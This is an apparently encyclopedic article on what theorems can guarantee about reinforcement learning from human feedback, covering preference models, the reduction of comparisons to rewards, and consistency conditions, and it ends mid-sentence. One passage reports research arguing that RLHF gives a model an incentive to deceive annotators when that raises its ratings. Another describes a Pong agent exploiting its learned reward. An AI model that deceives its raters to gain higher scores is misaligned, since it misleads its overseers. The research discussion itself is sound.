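# Theoretical guarantees of reinforcement learning from human feedback as a form of preference learning

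## What RLHF does and what a guarantee about it would say

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's judgements of its outputs. Usually a person picks the better of two outputs. Developers fit a scoring function to many such choices, then train the model further so that its outputs score well. They use RLHF mostly on language models, which at first learn only to continue text. RLHF trains them to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games. They needed it because people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write down a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is not clear what function of the robot's sensor readings should count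 as success.

RLHF is well documented to change behaviour in the desired direction. A theoretical guarantee, by contrast, is a theorem that the trained model comes within a stated distance of the best possible one if people's choices and the training data meet certain conditions. Stating such a theorem requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning.

### Policies, rewards and decision processes

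A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, given the text before it, gives $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that policy $\pi$ answers $x$ with $y$. A reward function assigns a number to each response or course of behaviour, with higher numbers meaning better. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with high expected reward.

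The standard setting for that search is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by six components, which a chatbot can illustrate. The states are the possible conversations so far, and the actions are the messages the chatbot can send. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, which here depends on the user's reply. A reward function scores each message in its context. An initial distribution gives the probability of each way a conversation can open. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The return of a conversation is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the goal is a policy with the highest expected return. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, which is trivially true if the state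 contains the whole conversation.

An MDP can give credit for patience. A clarifying question may be worth little when the chatbot asks it and a lot two messages later. A contextual bandit, the one-step version of the problem, has no room for this: a prompt arrives, the policy gives one response, the response earns one reward, and the episode is over. The expected reward is then simply

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

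*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets up training as a bandit of this kind, and the formulas below use the same form. In it, a clarifying question earns only the immediate reward that the reward function assigns it.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. An agent acted in a simulated environment. People watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict those choices, and the agent learned to maximise the network's output. The network is the reward model, an estimate of a reward function fitted to comparison data. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the task's true reward. A typical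 comparison took contractors three to five seconds. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Qbert it never learned to clear the first level. The method also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no reward function to start from, using about 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the approach to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, with about 40 contractors as labellers. Their pipeline had three steps.

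1. Labellers wrote demonstrations of good responses, and supervised training on about 13,000 prompts taught the model to imitate them. The result serves as the reference policy, the model before preference training.
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so between 6 and 36 per prompt. A reward model learned to predict them.
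3. A reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, adjusted the policy to earn high scores from the reward model on 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all.

Labellers then preferred the outputs of the largest resulting model, InstructGPT, in 85% of comparisons with plain GPT-3. They even preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

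Step 2 needs a bridge from choices to numbers, and both papers take it from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ for the preference probability, the probability that a person drawn from the labellers picks $y$ over $y'$. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

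The link function $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a preference probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, it is the logistic function. If one response has reward 2 and another has reward 1, the difference is 1 and $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so about 73 labellers in 100 should pick the first. A difference of 3 would raise that to about 95, and equal rewards would give 50. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, as Christiano and colleagues note, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

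The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as rewards of 2 and 1. Comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero is. Ouyang and colleagues set it by convention, shifting the reward model so that the labellers' demonstrations score 0 on average.

Fitting goes by maximum likelihood: among the reward functions that the network can represent, choose the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. If $y_w$ is the winner of a comparison and $y_l$ the loser, this amounts to minimising the average of

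$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

A reward model that scores the winner 2 and the loser 1 has a loss of 0.31 on that comparison. If the labeller had chosen the other way, the loss would have been 1.31. If 73 of 100 labellers pick $y$ over $y'$, the total loss is smallest when the gap between the scores is $\log(73/27)$, or 0.99, which is very close to the gap that generated the choices. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers made noisy but far from random judgements, agreeing with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same preference probability and labellers chose independently, that rate would correspond to a preference probability of about 0.84 and a reward gap of about 1.6.

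Step 3 does not maximise the reward model's score alone. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty for straying from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\hat r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The expected logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty is $2.3\lambda$ for a response that the new policy gives ten times as often as the reference policy. The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula, but PPO only approaches that policy in small steps. The objective for the main InstructGPT models also includes a term that rewards predicting ordinary text, because preference training alone had made the models worse at some standard language tasks.

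The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only near the data it was trained on. Christiano and colleagues used no such penalty, and when they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the true reward. On Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. To prevent this, they kept collecting comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed.

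### Human comparisons in current training

Laboratories no longer rely on human comparisons alone. Where a program can check an answer, as with code that must pass tests, the check supplies the reward. Otherwise, a language model may judge the answer, a practice known as AI feedback. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes using both methods. DeepSeek uses rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it has replaced the separate reward model of conventional RLHF with the model under training, which grades responses against written rubrics. Training improves the model's grading along with its answers, and DeepSeek reports that this approach needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

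Other developers have kept more of the classical pipeline. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company StepFun, divides training into tasks with checkable rewards and tasks without, and assigns RLHF to the second group. A language model trained on preference pairs compares each response with a fixed reference response, and StepFun converts the model's confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate, which serves as the reward. In each round, StepFun samples 512 prompts with 8 responses each for human-preference tasks and 256 prompts with 16 responses each for reasoning, so both groups get 4,096 responses. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data as part of the model's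 post-training data.

This changes where the theorems apply more than what they establish. A theorem about learning from comparisons covers the part of the reward that comes from comparisons, but not the part that comes from a unit test. If a language model makes the comparisons, the theorem can at best show that training recovers the reward function behind that model's choices. Someone still has to show that those choices match people's. Small engineering decisions can also change what the policy maximises. StepFun lowers the score of long responses and gives zero reward to fabricated citations, so its policy maximises something other than the fitted preferences. A win rate also differs from the underlying score. Both rank single responses to a prompt in the same order, but they can disagree about which of two stochastic policies is better on average.

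### The argument from comparisons to a good policy

The case for expecting RLHF to work, stated as a theorem would need it, has four premises.

1. What people want can be written as a reward function $r^*$.
2. People's comparisons arise from $r^*$ through a known link function.
3. The reward model can represent $r^*$, and the data cover the responses that matter.
4. Optimisation gets close to the best policy for the learned reward.

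Therefore the trained policy is close to the best by people's own lights.

Premise 1 is easy to overlook. Christiano and colleagues call preferences "generated by" a reward function when a person always prefers the clip with the higher total reward, and they measure their agents' success numerically only where such a function exists. Where none exists, they state the goal in plain words and have a person judge how well the agent met it. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the field tacitly makes a closely related assumption, that the function fitted to people's choices has the same optimal policy as the true reward.

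The word "known" makes premise 2 a strong assumption. The published algorithm of Christiano and colleagues modifies the logistic function by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so no preference probability can exceed 0.95, however large the gap in reward. Suppose 94% of labellers prefer one response to another. The gap in reward is 2.8 under the plain Bradley–Terry model and 4.5 under the version with random answers, and an analyst cannot tell from that percentage alone which number is right.

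Premise 3 combines two conditions. Realisability is the assumption that $r^*$ is among the functions the reward model can represent. Coverage is how well the compared responses represent those that the trained policy, or the best policy, would produce. A reward model's accuracy on new comparisons is only indirect evidence for either condition. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons from four-fifths of their labellers and tested them on comparisons from the remaining fifth. The models predicted those labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, which is respectable given that labellers agree with each other only 72.6% of the time. But the test comparisons were of the same general kind as the training data, and optimisation can lead a policy to produce different kinds of responses.

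A little algebra shows how the premises combine. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected reward under $r^*$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected score under the reward model. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the trained one. The suboptimality of $\hat\pi$, how far its expected reward falls short of the best, splits exactly into

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

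Premise 4 concerns the middle bracket, which is small if the trained policy scores nearly as well as any other on the learned reward. The KL penalty adds to this bracket, since keeping the policy near the reference lowers its score somewhat. The outer brackets are the reward model's errors on the responses the best policy would give and on those the trained policy does give. If the reward model is never off by more than 0.1 on any of those responses, and the trained policy's score is within 0.05 of the best policy's, the suboptimality is at most 0.25. The reward's unknown zero point does not matter, because a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels between the outer brackets.

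The error $\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$ is the more troublesome of the two reward-model errors because training favors responses with high scores, and some scores are high by mistake. In the endless Pong rallies, for example, the agent did well on the learned reward and badly on the game's own reward. Kaufmann and colleagues note more generally that developers fit a reward model to predict comparisons but then use it to train a policy, and that this mismatch can produce suboptimal policies.

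Together the premises are sufficient for the conclusion, but they may not each be necessary, so refuting one removes the guarantee without showing that training fails. In the robotics experiments, for example, the contractors made mistakes, yet training on their comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. The conclusion also concerns only the preferences of the people who made the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have aligned their model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and stated preferences may not match what people intend.

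### Kinds of guarantee

Theorems that support the argument differ in how much data they assume. With unlimited data, every relevant preference probability is known exactly, and the question is whether those probabilities determine the reward function, or at least the best policy. If they don't, no amount of labelling can solve the problem. Even when they do, the guarantee may be of little practical use if the number of comparisons required is extremely large.

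Guarantees with finite data typically state that after $n$ comparisons, with probability at least 95% (or some other chosen level) over the random sampling of the data, the suboptimality is below a bound that shrinks as $n$ grows. For the earlier pair with rewards 2 and 1, if 73 of 100 labellers choose the better response, a 95% confidence interval for the gap in reward runs from about 0.6 to 1.5. With 10,000 labellers and the same proportion, it runs from 0.95 to 1.04. In practice, laboratories spread labels thinly over tens of thousands of prompts rather than collecting 10,000 for one pair. What the reward model learns from one pair therefore has to carry over to others, so finite-data theorems rely heavily on realisability and coverage. Where learning proceeds in rounds, with new comparisons in each, theorists often bound the regret instead, which is the shortfall summed over all the rounds.

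Theorems also differ in whether they bound the worst case or the average over reward functions. A worst-case guarantee holds for every reward function in some class, including the one on which the method does worst. An average-case guarantee assumes a probability distribution over reward functions and bounds the expected shortfall. It can be much tighter, but the reader has to accept the distribution. The same distinction applies to prompts. The quantity $J(\pi)$ is an average over prompts, so a policy that is perfect on 99% of them and falls short by 10 on the rest has a suboptimality of only 0.1. A bound on $J$ alone is not enough to identify the prompts on which the policy falls short.

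## RLHF as a case of preference-based reinforcement learning

Most theorems that bear on RLHF concern a wider problem, preference-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives no rewards from its environment and learns its goal only from comparisons between courses of behaviour. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two research groups introduced the problem independently in 2011. The term has overlapped with "RLHF" ever since. Christiano and colleagues called their method preference-based, and later writers cite it as a founding work of RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues use "RLHF" as the broader term because people can also give feedback as numerical ratings, corrections or instructions in words. But the InstructGPT reward model learned from comparisons alone, so theorems about preference-based reinforcement learning apply to that kind of training when their assumptions hold.

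### An environment without rewards

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives a definition that covers most cases of interest. An episode has $H$ steps, with states, actions and transitions as in any MDP. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, $\tau$. A comparison oracle replaces the reward function. It stands in for the human labeller, taking two trajectories and returning the preferred one. The agent may submit only trajectories it has produced, because people may be unable to judge artificial ones, such as a screen of random pixels.

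Different choices of state, action and episode length give the familiar special cases.

| Setting | State | Action | Steps per episode | What people compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling bandit | none | one option from a menu | 1 | two options |
| Language model, whole response | prompt | complete response | 1 | two responses to a prompt |
| Language model, token by token | prompt and text so far | next token | length of the response | two responses to a prompt |
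| Simulated robot | positions and speeds | forces on the joints | length of the clip | two clips |

The dueling bandit is the oldest of these. A learner repeatedly picks two options, such as two ways of ranking search results, and learns only which one the user prefers. Wang and colleagues trace the use of a hidden utility with a link function to 2009 work on this problem. Adding a prompt that changes each round turns the dueling bandit into the form of language-model RLHF that Ouyang and colleagues used.

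Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, treats a response as a trajectory of tokens instead of a single action. The next state is just the old text with the chosen token added, so the environment is trivial. A given response has the same probability in both views. If the reward depends only on the finished response, each policy also has the same expected reward in both, so the same policies are optimal. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, which count as actions in the first view and as final states in the second. A bound that grows with the number of states or actions is therefore useless in either view, and a useful bound has to depend on how complicated the reward function is.

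The definition does not specify how the oracle's preference probabilities arise. In the hidden-reward version, each probability is obtained by applying a link function to a difference in an unobserved reward $r^*$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the general version, the probabilities can take any values, provided that $P(\tau \succ \tau')$ and $P(\tau' \succ \tau)$ add up to 1. The hidden-reward version is much more restrictive. Suppose 73 labellers in 100 prefer A to B and 73 in 100 prefer B to C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each gap in reward is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and 88 labellers in 100 must prefer A to C. Under the general version, that number could be 60, or it could be 30, in which case the majority's preferences would form a cycle. No reward function can produce such a cycle, and "the best policy" then loses its usual meaning. In that case, Wang and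 colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, a policy that is preferred at least half the time against every other. The reduction below needs the hidden reward.

### Other descriptions of human feedback

Preference-based reinforcement learning models the labeller only as a source of noisy answers to questions. Several other formalisms describe in more detail how those answers arise.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model each kind of feedback as a choice. To apply their formalism, one specifies the set $\mathcal{C}$ of options the person could have chosen and a grounding function $\psi$, which translates each option into a trajectory. The person then picks option $c$ with probability

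$$P(c) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

The choice sharpness $\beta$ is zero for someone who picks at random and large for someone who nearly always picks the best option. If the options are two trajectories, the formula reduces to $\sigma(\beta(r(\tau) - r(\tau')))$, which is the Bradley–Terry model with the reward multiplied by $\beta$.

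The formalism is useful for feedback that doesn't look like a comparison. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so they have chosen the trajectory in which it stops where it is over the one in which it carries on. Praise and punishment are also comparisons, since experiments show that people reward a learner relative to what they expected of it. On this reading, a thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply means the user expected something better, which is weaker evidence than a low score on an absolute scale. Because every kind of feedback has a probability under the same reward function, a developer can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons became more informative later.

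Inferring preferences from behaviour requires knowing which options were available, and an analyst often has to guess them. Suppose a labeller has only two minutes and writes a short answer. An analyst who assumes the labeller could have written an answer of any length will infer a preference for short answers. Comparisons avoid this problem because the analyst knows which two options the labeller saw.

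In this formalism, a demonstration is a choice from the set of all possible trajectories. Inferring a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), so IRL and the reward-modelling step of RLHF can share one statistical model and differ only in the options being chosen from. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023) used this connection to derive error bounds for both RLHF and one form of IRL. Rawat, however, argues that RLHF is not an inverse problem in the IRL sense, because IRL is used to explain observed behaviour, whereas RLHF learns a reward from people's judgements and uses it to solve a decision problem.

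The disagreement is more about purpose than mathematics. Rawat applies results from IRL to RLHF when he discusses how far the data determine the reward. In practice, though, IRL needs good demonstrations and struggles to produce a policy better than the demonstrator, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. In RLHF, a labeller can recognise a good backflip without being able to do one.

### Assistance games

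*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the human as a player in a game with a robot. Both act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines it. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

One of their examples shows what the extra player adds. A person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and then the robot makes a much larger batch. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and the robot initially considers every value equally likely. The robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.51, a person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. If the robot takes this as an expert's best effort, it can infer only that $\theta$ is above one half, so it makes 90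 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person had instead made one of each, giving up 0.02, a robot that understood the signal would have made 50 of each, worth 50.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the robot's best response to a person who acts as if alone, but acting that way is generally not the best way to teach the robot. The same could be true of comparisons. A labeller who knows how developers will use an answer may choose strategically, for instance to correct a fault in the model, and the Bradley–Terry model does not account for this.

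RLHF fits into this framework as a game with two phases. In the first, labellers compare responses according to a fixed rule, the Bradley–Terry model. In the second, the language model acts alone. Because it receives no further evidence about the reward, its best policy maximises the average reward over all possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities given the comparisons. In practice, RLHF instead maximises a single fitted reward function.

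Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF gives a model an incentive to deceive annotators whenever deception raises its ratings, and that training on single responses discourages clarifying questions. In an assistance game, the human remains a player and the model's payoff is the true reward, so the model gains nothing from a good rating for a bad response, and it benefits from asking a question if the human's answer is useful enough.

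These advantages require a model of how the human behaves, which is much more demanding than a link function. The computation is also harder. Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that, for a fixed human policy, finding the best assistant amounts to solving a partially observable MDP, in which part of the state (here $\theta$) is hidden from the agent. Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistants on house-building in a version of the game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. An assistant trained with PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, contributed essentially nothing to the houses, and a carefully tuned version built 7% of them. An assistant that combined planning with predictions of the human's actions built 27%. It cut the simulated human's building actions from 200 to 158 and also reduced the work of real participants.

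*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. In each round, the human privately observes the current preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only the action. Regret compares the total reward with that of the best pair of policies in hindsight, so it counts failures of communication on either side. The guarantees require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game begins, which excludes assistants that change what their users want. The paper also proves that learning faces fundamental limits without this condition.

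### Turning comparisons back into rewards

A more direct way to get a guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning with a hidden reward is to reuse the many existing algorithms that provably find good policies when the environment supplies rewards. Wang and colleagues do this by placing an interface between such an algorithm and the human labellers. The interface gives the algorithm the reward it needs for each trajectory.

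1. Start with a class of candidate reward functions that contains $r^*$. Run a random policy once and keep the resulting trajectory, $\tau_0$, as a fixed point of comparison.
2. When the algorithm produces a trajectory $\tau$, compute how much better than $\tau_0$ it is according to each remaining candidate.
3. If these differences all lie within a small tolerance of one another, return any of them as the reward. Nobody has to compare anything.
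4. Otherwise, have people compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ a total of $m$ times. Return the difference in reward that would produce the observed share of votes. If 88 in 100 prefer $\tau$ and the link function is logistic, the label is 2.
5. Discard the candidates that fit the labels collected so far too poorly, and continue.

StepFun's practice of scoring each response against a fixed reference response resembles step 4, although a language model does the comparing there.

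The proof must show that the labels are accurate and that step 4 is rare. With enough votes, the observed share is close to the true preference probability, so the label from step 4 is close to the true difference in reward. The true reward function $r^*$ therefore fits the labels well and is never discarded. The labels from step 3 are accurate too, because when the remaining candidates nearly agree and $r^*$ is among them, any of them is nearly right. The labels measure reward relative to $\tau_0$, which only shifts all rewards by the same constant.

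Step 4 is rare because each use of it rules out some candidates. People are consulted only if a surviving candidate is noticeably wrong about $\tau$ despite fitting all the earlier labels. How often this can happen depends on the eluder dimension, $d$, of the class of candidates. This is the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which, for each trajectory, two candidates can be close on all the earlier ones and yet differ by more than a set tolerance on this one. If the reward is a weighted sum of 20 known features, $d$ is roughly 20 (up to a logarithmic factor), because about 20 well-chosen measurements determine the weights. For a small environment with a separate reward for each action in each state, $d$ is roughly the number of state–action pairs.

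The theorem, Theorem 4 in the paper, makes three assumptions:

- The class of candidates contains $r^*$.
- The link function $\sigma$ is known, gives 1/2 for equal rewards, and has a slope of at least $\alpha > 0$ over the whole range of possible reward differences.
- The underlying algorithm finds a policy with suboptimality at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, even if every reward it receives is wrong by up to $g(\epsilon)$.

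Then the algorithm with the interface finds a policy with suboptimality at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. It needs no more episodes in the environment than the original algorithm, and the number of human comparisons is at most of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. One factor of $d$ is the number of trajectories that people have to judge. The rest is $m$, the number of votes on each. It also grows with $d$, because small errors in the labels add up when the interface decides which candidates to discard.

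The tolerance $g(\epsilon)$ is often reasonable. In environments small enough to tabulate, any algorithm with a guarantee can tolerate errors of $\epsilon/(4H)$ in each step's reward if it is run with a target suboptimality of $\epsilon/2$. Wang and colleagues also show how to make any algorithm robust by replacing each reward with a random high or low value whose average equals that reward. A tiny error in the reward then barely changes the probability of any sequence of values. However, this method gives a tolerance of only one divided by the number of episodes, so the bound on comparisons grows with the square of the number of episodes.

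### The cost of lopsided choices

$\alpha$ can dominate everything else in the formula. The logistic function is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, and it flattens quickly on either side. The slope is therefore smallest at the largest possible difference in reward.

| Largest difference in reward | Share preferring the better trajectory | Smallest slope $\alpha$ | $1/\alpha^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
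| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 26 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 485 million |

When labellers almost always prefer the same trajectory, their comparisons show which trajectory is better but give almost no information about how much better. If two trajectories differ by 10 in total reward, only one labeller in about 22,000 picks the worse one. If 10,000 people compare the pair, there is a 64% chance that they all agree, and unanimity is also consistent with a difference of 12 or 20.

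Longer episodes allow larger differences in total reward. If each step earns between 0 and 1, two ten-step trajectories can differ by 10, and the bound can grow exponentially with episode length. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and conjecture that a more local measure of the slope could replace the global minimum. Comparing single steps would also help, since the differences would never exceed 1. Single-step comparisons suit chess better than language models, where people would have to judge whether one token was a better continuation than another.

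The theorem's factor of $1/\alpha^2$ comes partly from the method of proof, which allows for as much random variation in the votes as there would be if people were evenly split. Votes on lopsided pairs vary much less, and for a single pair the standard statistical calculation gives $1/\alpha$ instead. At a difference of 10, this reduces the factor from 485 million to 22,000, but the factor still grows exponentially with the difference.

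The choice of $\tau_0$ matters in practice for the same reason. For a language model, a random policy would produce gibberish, so nearly every response from the trained model would beat it unanimously. A typical response from the reference policy would be a more useful comparison.

More consistent labellers can make the problem worse. If the range of rewards is fixed and the choice sharpness $\beta$ varies, the slope at the end of the range is largest, and the bound smallest, when people prefer the best trajectory to the worst about 82% of the time. The bound is larger below that rate because the votes are noisier, and larger above it because they approach unanimity. With perfectly consistent labellers, $\alpha$ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. Wang and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons may then fail to determine the best policy.

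### What "no harder" means

Wang and colleagues conclude that RLHF "may not be more difficult than standard RL". The theorem supports this when difficulty is measured by the number of episodes in the environment, because an algorithm that can learn from rewards can learn from comparisons with the same number of episodes. The claim is relative, so a problem that takes a billion episodes with rewards may still take a billion with comparisons.

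Learning from preferences may still require many comparisons. One example is a small environment with 50 state–action pairs and ten steps per episode, where people compare single steps, so $1/\alpha^2$ is only 26. For the standard algorithm Wang and colleagues use here, the bound on episodes is proportional to $H^3 \times 50/\epsilon^2$ and the bound on comparisons to $H^2 \times 50^2 \times 26/\epsilon^2$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that's about 130 comparisons per episode. Both figures are upper bounds, and the true requirements may be much lower. In another setting, Wang and colleagues reduce the dependence on $d$ by building comparisons directly into the learning algorithm, but the factor $1/\alpha^2$ remains.

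The theorem's guarantee of no extra episodes is valuable for a physical robot, which wears out and runs in real time. It is less valuable for a language model, because generating another response takes little compute and human judgement is the expensive part.

The votes in step 4 also have to be independent. The interface concentrates many votes on a few pairs, the opposite of usual laboratory practice. Asking one person the same question 1,000 times would mostly produce the same answer. Asking 1,000 people avoids that, but then the "noise" includes real differences in taste. Rankings don't solve this problem. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, a ranking of $K$ items can replace about $K/2$ independent comparisons. To use this, a labeller would have to rank many copies of the same two trajectories as if each copy were new, which Wang and colleagues consider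 improbable.

The theorem covers a different procedure from the one that trained InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues fitted a single reward model and then optimised against it. Wang and colleagues warn that, without a good initial dataset, learning the whole reward function first requires exploration at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. Their interface avoids this by learning the reward only for what the algorithm encounters. But it has to keep track of every reward function that remains plausible, which is manageable for a small table of rewards and much harder for a large neural network. None of their worked examples is a neural network. The theorem establishes that comparisons are not an obstacle in principle when a hidden reward exists, the link function is known and the range of rewards is moderate. It does not establish whether the usual pipeline succeeds under the same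 conditions, which depends on which responses people compared.

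## When a single reward function can represent people's comparisons

Recovering rewards from comparisons requires that a hidden reward function $r^*$ exists and that the link function is known. Labellers supply only choices, which reveal preference probabilities. Most sets of preference probabilities do not fit the Bradley–Terry model for any reward function, but there is an exact condition for those that do.

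### The triangle condition

Fix a prompt and write the log-odds of a preference as

$$\ell(y,y') = \log \frac{P(y \succ y')}{P(y' \succ y)}.$$

This is 0 if labellers split evenly, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ if two-thirds prefer $y$, and negative if most prefer $y'$. Under the Bradley–Terry model it equals $r(y) - r(y')$. Going around any three responses A, B and C, every reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

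$$\ell(A,B) + \ell(B,C) + \ell(C,A) = 0.$$

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the converse. For any fixed response $y_0$, let $r(y) = \ell(y, y_0)$. If the log-odds sum to zero around the triangle $y$, $y'$, $y_0$, then $\ell(y,y') = \ell(y,y_0) - \ell(y',y_0) = r(y) - r(y')$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. A different choice of $y_0$ only adds a constant to the reward.

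Taking exponentials turns the condition into a statement about probabilities:

$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C).$$

Suppose three people each judge a different one of the three pairs. The left side is the probability that their answers form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, and the right side is the probability of the opposite cycle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both cycles can occur by chance, but they must be equally likely. If the three responses are equally good, a quarter of these triples of answers will be cycles on average. Cycles are therefore evidence against the model only if one tends to occur more often than the other.

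People usually compare only some of the pairs. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the general condition that the log-odds must sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs, however long. If people compare every response only with one fixed reference, as in Wang and colleagues' interface, there are no loops, so a reward function can fit any preference probabilities. The same is true of a dataset with two responses per prompt. Such data cannot test the condition, but the reward model still predicts preferences for pairs that nobody compared.

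### A cycle and a consistent ordering that both fail

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) work through a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Each log-odds is $\log 2$, so the sum is $3 \log 2 \approx 2.08$ instead of zero. Pooling labellers who are each consistent can produce exactly these probabilities, for example when a third rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Changing the link function doesn't help, because a reward function would still have to put A above B, B above C and C above A.

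The condition can also fail when everyone agrees on the ranking. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.6. This would happen if a fifth of labellers could see that A is best and C worst, and the rest guessed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps from A to B and from B to C are each $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$, so the gap from A to C is 0.81 and the model predicts that 69% of labellers prefer A to C, not 60%. No strictly increasing link function would fit either, since the gap from A to C is larger than the other two and would have to give a larger majority.

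In other cases a reward function can represent the comparisons, and only the link function is wrong. If three responses have rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assume, then 84% prefer each response to the next one down and 93% prefer the best to the worst. The plain Bradley–Terry model would use the two 84% figures to predict that 97% prefer the best to the worst. The triangle condition therefore fails even though the preferences come from a reward function. The condition tests the reward function and the logistic link together, so a failure rules out a reward function only if no other strictly increasing link would fit either, as in the first two examples.

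### What fitting finds when the condition fails

Maximum likelihood returns a reward function whether or not the condition holds. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the expected loss of a fitted reward $\hat r$ is, up to a constant factor on the second term,

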